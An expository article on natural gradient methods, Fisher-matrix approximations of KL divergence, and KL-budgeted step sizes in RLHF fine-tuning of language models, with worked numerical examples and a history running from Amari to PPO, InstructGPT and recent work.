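# Natural gradient and KL-constrained updates in language model fine-tuning

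## Background: language models as distributions, and the stages of RLHF

Natural gradient methods and KL-constrained updates set a training step by how much it changes a model's output probabilities, whereas ordinary training sets it by how much it changes the model's parameters. Researchers developed these methods from the 1990s on, for small neural networks and simulated robots. They matter for language models because developers now fine-tune these models (train them further after general training on text) to earn a reward, and a model that changes too much in the process can get worse at everything else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists examples of such failures: nonsensical or repeated text, answers that switch language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in extremely wrong answers.

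### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads a text and produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so even a model this small has parameter changes that don't affect its output.

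The generating software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In this case, the actions are tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.665 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.41 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.21. One forward pass through the model computes every term of that sum in a form that software can differentiate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *A First-Principles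 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the standard formulas of reinforcement learning therefore carry over to text generation without approximation.

### Score, gradient step and learning rate

The score is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. If the parameters are the three logits above, a token's score is the vector with 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. For "no" this gives (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). The scores average to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities, because the probabilities always sum to one.

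A gradient step multiplies the gradient $g$ by a learning rate $\alpha$ and adds the result to the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha g$. With the score of "no" as the gradient and a learning rate of 0.5, one step changes the logits to 1.667, 1.378 and −0.045, and the probabilities to 0.518, 0.388 and 0.094. The probability of "no" rises from about a quarter to 0.388.

The developer cannot tell from the learning rate that the probabilities will move by this much. *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained* (van Heeswijk, 2022) illustrates the problem with normal distributions. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 is the same parameter change whatever the standard deviation, but the old and new curves barely overlap if the standard deviation is 0.3 and are hard to tell apart if it is 3. A misjudged step also does more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised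 learning, where the data stay fixed and the next pass can correct the error. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own next batch of data, and a bad policy may generate data with little to learn from.

### KL divergence and total variation

The usual measure of how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of their probabilities under the first of them:

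$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. For the step above, it is 0.050 nats with the old distribution first and 0.053 with the new one first. These values are close because the step was small. For two distributions that split two outcomes 50/50 and 99.9/0.1, the divergence is 2.76 nats with the even split first and 0.69 with the uneven split first. The larger value arises because the first distribution gives substantial probability to an outcome that has almost no probability under the second.

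For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, the divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. Van Heeswijk's narrow curves are then 5.56 nats apart and his wide ones 0.056, a factor of a hundred for the same change in the parameter. (The lecture note prints 0.82 and 0.023, which do not fit the formula, though the ordering is right.)

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence by sampling responses from the first distribution and averaging the log-ratio. Lambert shows this method in a few lines of code. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small differences at each token can add up to a large KL divergence over a long response. Any figure in nats therefore needs a note on whether it is per token or per response.

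Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. For the step above, it is (0.147 + 0.143 + 0.004)/2 = 0.147. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, which makes it easier to interpret than a KL divergence in nats. The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence; for this step, the two values are 0.022 and 0.050. So if the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, no set of outputs has become more or less likely by more than ten percentage points.

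### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The best-known description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), in which OpenAI researchers turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to give those answers a higher probability. The resulting model is the starting point for the other two stages.

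In the second stage, the team fitted a reward model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model is a copy of a fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained so that the difference between two responses' rewards matches the log-odds that a person prefers the first (the Bradley–Terry model). A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the first response. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward is an estimate of a rather noisy judgement.

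The last stage is policy optimisation. The model writes responses to 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

That comparison mixes the effect of the demonstrations with that of the reward. An earlier OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), separates them better. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with all three stages to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7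 billion parameters.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

Policy optimisation maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The parameters affect the reward only through which responses are drawn, and the reward itself has no derivative with respect to them. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \ln \pi$ solves this problem by turning the gradient of the expected reward into the expected value of the reward times the score, $\nabla \ln \pi$, which can be estimated from a sample of responses.

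Because the scores average to zero, subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient as it was, provided the baseline does not depend on the response drawn. The remainder is the advantage, $A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x)$, and the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

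Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the baseline is their average, 0.25, the advantage is 0.75 for the first response and −0.25 for each of the others, so the step raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the others. If the rewards were instead 101, 100, 100 and 100 and there were no baseline, each response would contribute a large term that raises its own probability, and the useful difference between them would emerge only after averaging over many samples. The earlier step towards "no" is what the formula gives for a single sample of that token with an advantage of 1.

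Implementations differ in where the baseline comes from. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, a second network called the critic predicts the remaining reward from a partial response, and each token gets its own advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses per prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and gives every token of a response the same advantage. Because the average includes the response's own reward, it is not independent of that response. With $G$ responses, this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is a more substantial change, since it gives more weight to prompts whose responses have nearly equal rewards.

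The derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can check the result and return 1 or 0, and the update is otherwise the same. Shen and colleagues recount that DeepSeek-R1 showed GRPO with such checkable rewards can produce strong mathematical reasoning. This procedure needs no reward model, but the developer still has to decide how far each step should move the policy.

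### A short history

Amari (1996) argued in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* that the ordinary gradient is not the direction of steepest descent in a neural network, because the Euclidean distance between two networks' parameters is not the right measure of how far apart the networks are. The paper proposed the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix (a measure of how sensitive the output probabilities are to each parameter change). *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) proved that learning from one example at a time with this gradient is asymptotically as accurate as the best method that uses all the data at once. Kakade (2001) applied the natural gradient to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient* and reported large gains on Tetris, although the ordinary gradient eventually reached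 the same performance in a smaller version of the game. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which replaces the fixed step size with a limit of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence of each update. TRPO trained simulated robots to hop and walk, while the natural gradient with a fixed step size produced no forward movement. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which needs only ordinary gradients and replaces the explicit limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20%. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied PPO to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and added a penalty for moving away from the original model, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The summarisation and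 InstructGPT projects kept both PPO and the penalty.

### Two uses of KL divergence

Since 2019, then, the standard recipe has contained two separate restraints on the policy, and KL divergence can serve as the measure for both.

One KL constraint limits how far a single update can move the policy. The responses in a batch come from the rollout policy, which is the model as the generating software ran it. They give a good estimate of the gradient only while the policy being trained stays close to the rollout policy. TRPO therefore imposes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rollout}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \delta$, averaged over the situations in the batch. After the update, the new policy generates the next batch, and the next update's KL is measured from that policy.

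The other is a penalty on total drift. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward with

$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which on average subtracts $\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed while the policy trains, and is most often the model from the supervised stage. The penalty is there to keep the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model learned its judgements. Note that the policy now stands first in the divergence, where in TRPO's limit it stands second.

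The two KL penalties are easy to confuse because they share notation. The PPO paper also tests a version with a KL penalty on each update, weighted by the same letter, $\beta$, and both papers describe a rule that adjusts $\beta$ until the divergence reaches a target. The targets are far apart. For single updates, Schulman and colleagues tried 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, the target for total drift was 8 nats over a continuation of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

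A KL limit on each update and a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model cannot replace each other. If a normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and each update moves its mean by 0.14, the KL divergence of each update is about 0.01 nats. After a hundred such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14 and the KL divergence from the starting point is about 100 nats, even though every update stayed within its limit. The penalty, however, does not limit the size of individual updates. When training starts from the reference model, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so the gradient of the KL divergence is also zero and the first step is as large as it would be without the penalty.

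## Predicting how far an update moves the model

To keep an update within a KL limit, a developer has to know how much KL divergence, in nats, a parameter change $\Delta$ will produce. The developer can take the step and compare the probabilities before and after, or estimate the divergence in advance as $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, computed from derivatives at the current parameters. Deriving this estimate requires only calculus and the fact that probabilities sum to one.

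### The score and the Fisher matrix

Write $s(y)$ for the score of an output $y$ (the notation omits the prompt). The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi s$,

$$0 = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s]$$

and scores average to zero for any parameters, not only for logits. The second derivatives of the sum are zero as well. Applying the product rule to $\pi s$ gives $\nabla^2 \pi = \pi\,(ss^\top + \nabla^2 \ln \pi)$, where $\nabla^2$ stands for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Summing over outputs and rearranging gives

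$$F = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top] = -\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \ln \pi_\theta]$$

The entry of $F$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the score's $i$th and $j$th entries. Because the score has mean zero, $F$ is also its covariance matrix. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) proves both steps for language model policies, assuming that the log-probabilities are differentiable and that the set of possible outputs does not depend on the parameters.

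For example, a model might choose among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the second token's logit as its only parameter. The score is 0.8 if the model draws the second token and −0.2 otherwise. Its mean is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, and its mean square is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The second derivative of the log-probability is −0.16 for every token, so the second formula gives the same Fisher value. The averages must be taken over the model's own outputs. If dataset labels are used instead, the average outer product is the empirical Fisher, and the identity no longer holds in general.

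### From the Fisher matrix to KL divergence

The log-probability of an output after the step is, to second order,

$$\ln\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(y) \approx \ln\pi_\theta(y) + \Delta^\top s(y) + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top \nabla^2\ln\pi_\theta(y)\,\Delta$$

The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is the old policy's average of $\ln\pi_\theta - \ln\pi_{\theta+\Delta}$. The first-order term drops out because the score has mean zero, and the Fisher identity turns the remaining term into

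$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the same derivation for GFlowNets, which are networks that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Because the first-order term is missing, the KL divergence for a small step is proportional to the square of the step's length, while the change in expected reward is roughly proportional to the length itself. Halving the step therefore roughly halves the gain in reward but cuts the KL divergence by about three quarters.

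The quadratic form is also a variance. To first order, the step changes the log-probability of an output by $\Delta^\top s$, and the variance of that change is $\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The predicted KL is half of this variance. For a language model, let $D$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters (the Jacobian) and $p$ the vector of token probabilities. At one position in the text,

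$$F = D^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)D$$

and $D\Delta$ is the first-order change in the logits. So the predicted KL at that position is half the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be.

A matrix is necessary because the effects of several parameters can add up or cancel. Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, gives an example with two independent normal variables of standard deviation 1, whose means are $3\theta_1 + \tfrac13\theta_2$ and $\tfrac13\theta_1$. The Fisher matrix is

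$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 9.11 & 1\\ 1 & 0.11\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing $\theta_1$ by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.046 nats, 82 times the 0.00056 nats produced by the same change in $\theta_2$. But if $\theta_1$ rises by 0.1 while $\theta_2$ falls by 0.9, the divergence is only 0.00056 nats, because the two changes cancel in the first mean. A method that used only the diagonal of $F$ would predict 0.09 nats for this step, about 160 times too much.

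The predicted KL does not depend on the choice of parameters. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives the change-of-variables rule $F_\theta = M^\top F_\phi M$, where $\phi$ is a smooth invertible function of $\theta$ with Jacobian $M$. A small step $\Delta$ in $\theta$ is a step of about $M\Delta$ in $\phi$, so the predicted KL is the same in both parameterizations. The length of the step, which the learning rate controls, does depend on the parameterization.

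### The other direction of KL

The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one has the same second-order term. Applying the approximation at the new parameters, with the step $-\Delta$ back to the old ones, gives $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F(\theta+\Delta)\Delta$. Since $F(\theta+\Delta)$ differs from $F(\theta)$ by an amount of order $\Delta$, and this difference is multiplied by $\Delta$ twice, replacing one matrix with the other changes the result only at third order.

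If the parameters are the logits themselves, both directions also have exact formulas:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) = \int_0^1 (1-\tau)\,\Delta^\top F(\theta+\tau\Delta)\,\Delta\, d\tau$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \int_0^1 \tau\,\Delta^\top F(\theta+\tau\Delta)\,\Delta\, d\tau$$

The old-to-new KL weights the Fisher matrix more heavily near the start of the step, and the new-to-old KL weights it more heavily near the end. If $F$ stayed constant, both integrals would equal $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Melo and colleagues state the old-to-new formula for a policy with any parameters, but it is not exact for all of them. Partway through the step, the second derivative of this KL averages over the old policy's outputs, while $F(\theta+\tau\Delta)$ averages over the outputs of the policy at that point. The two averages agree when the parameters are logits, but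 generally not when they are the weights of a deep network. The error is third order in $\Delta$, so their quadratic approximation still holds.

### A numerical check

The earlier example had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second logit rises by 0.354, the predicted KL is ½ × 0.16 × 0.354² = 0.010 nats, where 0.16 is the Fisher value for that logit. The new probabilities are 0.645, 0.263 and 0.092. The exact KL is 0.0107 nats from old to new and 0.0114 from new to old, so the prediction is too low by 7% and 12% respectively.

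The third-order terms account for nearly all of this error. For a single logit, the term is $\tfrac16 p(1-p)(1-2p)\Delta^3$ from old to new and twice that from new to old. Here the two values are 0.0007 and 0.0014. They are positive because the Fisher value $p(1-p)$ grows from 0.16 to 0.19 as the second token's probability rises. If the logit fell by 0.354 instead, the prediction would be slightly too high.

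When the second token's logit rises by 2.5, its probability goes from 0.2 to 0.75. The predicted KL divergence is 0.50 nats in both directions, while the exact values are 0.67 and 0.71. Adding the third-order terms changes the predictions to 0.75 and 1.00, so the first becomes more accurate and the second less accurate.

| Token's initial probability | Change in its logit | Predicted KL | Exact, old to new | Exact, new to old |
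|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.354 | 0.010 | 0.0107 | 0.0114 |
| 0.2 | +2.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.000001 | +10 | 0.00005 | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

### Where the approximation fails

In the last two rows of the table, the prediction is off by much more than 30%. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to $F$, which weights tokens by their current probabilities. If its logit rises by 10, its probability becomes about 2%. The exact KL from old to new is then over 400 times the prediction, and the KL from new to old is almost 4,000 times the prediction. A sampled estimate of $F$ would not help, because the token would appear about once in a million draws. The prediction can also be far too high. When a token with a probability of 0.1 almost disappears, the quadratic prediction keeps growing with the square of the logit change,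 although the token has only a tenth of the probability to lose.

*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a condition that rules out such cases. If two policies can produce the same outputs, and the log-ratio of their probabilities is small for every output, then both directions of KL equal half the variance of the log-ratio, with an error of third order in the largest log-ratio. A small average log-ratio is not enough, because individual outputs can still have large ones. For the one-in-a-million token, it is almost 10. The two policies may also fail to produce the same outputs, since text-generation software often discards all but the most probable tokens. If this leaves one policy with zero probability for a response that the other can produce, one direction of KL is infinite.

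If $F$ is zero in some direction, the predicted KL of a step in that direction is zero, but the probabilities may still change. They stay the same if the step raises every logit equally. In other cases the KL is nonzero but has only terms above second order. Suppose the second logit contains the product $ab$ of two weights that are both zero. The derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so the predicted KL of any step in these weights is zero. But if both weights rise to 1, the logit rises by 1 and the exact KL from old to new is 0.095 nats. The prediction also depends on which prompts were used to compute $F$. If a parameter change has no effect on the prompts in a batch, the KL predicted from that batch is zero, even if the change has a large effect on other prompts.

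These failures become more serious when the Fisher matrix also determines the direction of the update. The natural gradient multiplies the gradient by $F^{-1}$, so it can take very long steps in directions where $F$ is close to zero. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warns that such steps often leave the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Shrinking the whole update is a crude remedy because it also shortens the step in directions where its length was already reasonable. Martens recommends damping, which in its simplest form adds a multiple of the identity to $F$ before inverting it.

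### From one token to a whole response

The score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores, $s = \sum_t s_t$, so $ss^\top$ contains a product for every pair of positions. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that makes almost half a million pairs of different positions. They all average to zero if the model generates the response itself. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) proves this for the diagonal entries of $F$, and the same argument works for the whole matrix. Take two positions $u < t$ and fix the text before position $t$. That text already determines $s_u$, while $s_t$ has mean zero over the possible next tokens. The average of $s_u s_t^\top$ is therefore zero for every such text, and

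$$F_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t F(x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $F(x, y_{<t})$ is the Fisher matrix of the next token after that text.

The products are zero on average, but not necessarily in a single response. Suppose the three-token model generates two tokens independently, and both share the parameter that sets the second logit. The Fisher value of the response is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. If both tokens happen to be the second one, the squared score of the response is 1.6² = 2.56, while the sum of the two tokens' squared scores is 1.28. Omitting the products can therefore reduce noise when a program estimates $F$ from a few samples. The proof also assumes that the current model generated the tokens. If a person or an older model wrote the response, $s_t$ need not have mean zero given the preceding text, and the products may not average to zero.

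KL divergence follows an exact rule of the same form. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that the KL of a whole response is the sum over positions of the expected KL of the next token, with the preceding text drawn from the first of the two policies. A KL of 0.001 nats per token therefore comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. At 0.001 nats, a token's log-probability typically changes by about 0.045, so its probability changes by about 4.5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-probability of a response from the old policy falls by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two responses that were equally likely can easily end up differing in probability by a factor of seven.

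The quadratic prediction can still be accurate at 1 nat per response. The exact KL from the old policy to the new one is a sum of next-token divergences over text that the old policy wrote, and each divergence is small enough for the approximation to hold. How the KL is spread over the tokens therefore matters more than its total, because the prediction would fail for those tokens if the whole nat were concentrated on a few of them. For the KL from new to old, the preceding text comes from the new policy, which adds a source of error that does not exist for a single token.

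### The Hessian of a supervised loss

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln\pi$ of the token in the data. The Hessian of this loss, $H$, is easy to confuse with $F$, because both are averages of the second derivatives of $-\ln\pi$. Martens traces the difference to the outputs over which they average: the model's own for $F$ and the recorded ones for $H$. By the chain rule, $H$ has two parts. For one position, where the recorded token is $y$,

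$$H = D^\top H_L D + \sum_j \big(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,\nabla^2 z_j$$

Here $H_L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits $z_j$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. $D^\top H_L D$ is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian we would get if the logits were linear in the parameters. The residual is the sum of the logits' second derivatives with respect to the parameters, weighted by the prediction errors.

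For softmax probabilities with cross-entropy, $H_L$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. This does not depend on the recorded token, so the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix equals $F$ for the same preceding text. Martens shows that the equality holds whenever the loss is a negative log-probability and the network's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, such as the logits of a softmax or the mean of a normal distribution. The equality fails if one counts the softmax as part of the network and takes the probabilities as its output, because the Gauss–Newton matrix then becomes the outer product of the score at the recorded token. In the three-token example, that is 0.64 or 0.04, depending on the label, instead of 0.16.

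The residual can be large enough to reverse the sign of the Hessian. Suppose the second logit's first and second derivatives with respect to a parameter are both 1. Then $F$ is 0.16 as before. If the recorded token is the second one, the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the Hessian is 0.16 − 0.8 = −0.64. With any other recorded token, the error is 0.2 and the Hessian is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36. Averaging the two Hessians using the model's probabilities gives 0.2 × (−0.64) + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.16, which equals $F$. So the residual averages to zero if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, even though no single prediction is certain.

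Martens also writes that $H$ and the Gauss–Newton matrix are equal for networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. This is true of second derivatives within one layer but not between layers, because the product of two weights has a mixed second derivative of 1, however simple the units are.

The Gauss–Newton matrix never represents the curvature as negative, which is an advantage for optimisation. A quadratic model with negative curvature predicts unlimited improvement in some direction, so the proposed step is infinitely long unless something else limits it. Contributions from different examples also can't cancel, which should make the matrix easier to estimate from a small batch. Several groups found that it works much better than the Hessian for training neural networks. However, Martens calls his explanations speculative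 and says that his convergence results do not fully explain the difference.

### The Hessian of expected reward

In the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the expression for $\nabla^2\pi$ gives $\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}[R\,(ss^\top + \nabla^2\ln\pi)]$. Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes nothing, because $ss^\top + \nabla^2\ln\pi$ averages to zero by the Fisher identity. With the advantage $A$,

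$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[A\,(ss^\top + \nabla^2\ln\pi_\theta)\big]$$

If every response earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and so is this Hessian. The Fisher matrix stays the same, because it is the curvature of a KL divergence, and KL depends on the probabilities and not on what the responses are worth. (A KL penalty does bring $F$ into the objective: at the reference model, it adds $-\beta F$ to the Hessian.)

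Suppose the second of the three tokens earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The expected reward is 0.2, and its first and second derivatives with respect to the second logit are 0.16 and 0.096. For the logit's rise of 0.354, the second-order expansion gives a gain of 0.0566 + 0.0060 ≈ 0.0627, and the exact gain is 0.0626. If the first and third tokens earn the reward instead, the second derivative is −0.096. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the second derivative by ten. In all of these cases, $F$ is 0.16 and the predicted KL is 0.010 nats.

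The formula is exact if $s$ is the score of the whole response. Melo and colleagues present a version that sums a separate term for each token as the Hessian of their objective, but this version is not exact. It treats the advantages and the distribution of preceding text as fixed, when both depend on the parameters. Suppose two independent tokens earn a reward of 1 only if both are the second token. The expected reward is $p^2$ and its second derivative is 0.0896, but the per-token formula gives 0.0384. The difference comes from the products of scores at different positions. These products average to zero in $F$, but not when they are weighted by the response's advantage, which depends on the combination of tokens. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Lever, 2015) keeps the missing part as a separate pair of matrices. These are hard to estimate because they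 contain the gradient of the future reward, but they vanish at a local optimum if the policy is flexible enough to improve its behaviour in one situation without worsening it in another.

Because advantages are positive for some responses and negative for others, expected reward can curve upwards in one direction and downwards in another. Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the negative inverse of the Hessian, may then take a step that lowers the reward. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem but leaves out the reward. *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Barber, 2012) proposes a compromise that keeps only the term $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla^2\ln\pi]$ with non-negative rewards, which is the Fisher matrix with a reward weighting and a minus sign. In experiments on control problems, including Tetris and simulated robot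 arms, Furmston and Lever report that a method of this kind did significantly better than the natural gradient. This result is evidence about how fast a small policy improves, and it doesn't count against $F$ as a predictor of how far the policy moves, because the compromise matrix does not measure KL.

### The predicted KL in a training run

Melo and colleagues computed both quadratic predictions, for the KL and for the change in the objective, while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The full matrices would have had billions of rows, so they used only the last layer, where the score has a simple form, and calculated $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ without storing $F$. They compared GRPO in its usual cautious setting with GRPO and two other policy gradient methods in an aggressive setting, with five times the learning rate and one-twelfth the batch size. The three aggressive runs learned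 faster at first, then collapsed to an accuracy well below the original model's. Their predicted KL was very high during training, while the cautious run's stayed much lower.

The team's method, CAPO, uses these predictions to filter tokens. It calculates the step that each token would cause and leaves the token out of the update if its predicted KL is too large or its predicted effect on the objective falls outside a set range. The share of tokens removed peaked early at about 8% and later fell below 2%. CAPO stayed stable in the aggressive setting and needed 30 times fewer responses than cautious GRPO on the MATH problems, and 9 times fewer on an average of eight benchmarks. Because CAPO filters on both predictions, these results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the predicted KL. The training curves also compare predictions between runs, not with the KL that the updates caused,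 and the last-layer calculation leaves out changes in every other layer. The curves therefore support using the predicted KL as a warning sign of collapse, but they do not show that its value in nats is accurate.

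## Choosing the step size from a KL budget

The quadratic estimate $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ predicts the KL divergence of an update that the developer has already chosen. Setting the step is the reverse problem. The developer fixes the KL divergence that one update may cause, the KL budget $\delta$, and looks for the update that gains the most reward within it. To first order, an update $\Delta$ raises the expected reward by $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is the policy gradient, so the problem is

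$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \delta$$

### The direction and the length of the step

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into a price on KL divergence, and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$g^\top\Delta - \lambda\big(\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta - \delta\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $g = \lambda F\Delta$, or $\Delta = \tfrac1\lambda F^{-1}g$. The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. The budget then determines $\lambda$. The best update spends the whole budget, because a longer step in the same direction would gain more reward. Substituting $\Delta$ into $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta = \delta$ gives $g^\top F^{-1}g/2\lambda^2 = \delta$, and therefore

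$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

The predicted gain in reward is $\sqrt{2\delta\, g^\top F^{-1}g}$, so quadrupling the KL budget $\delta$ only doubles the predicted gain. Schulman and colleagues point out in the TRPO paper that limiting $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$ instead of the KL divergence gives the ordinary gradient, so the natural and ordinary gradient methods differ only in how they measure the size of a step.

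Martens shows that the direction of the best update within a KL budget approaches the natural gradient as the budget shrinks to zero. For any finite budget, the estimates of the reward and the KL divergence are both approximations.

### Why a fixed learning rate does not control movement

Suppose a policy chooses among three responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each response has its own logit. The second response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02). A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds these numbers to the logits. The predicted KL is half their probability-weighted variance, or about 0.0071 nats.

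Now suppose the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The gradient is (−0.0098, 0.0099, −0.0001), and the same learning rate produces a predicted KL of about 0.0000024 nats, about 3,000 times smaller than before. For a predicted KL of 0.01 nats, the developer would need a learning rate of 65 here and 1.2 for the earlier policy. Applying a rate of 65 to the earlier policy would make the second response almost certain and move the policy by 13 nats. So a rate that suits a policy whose good response is rare becomes far too high once that response is common.

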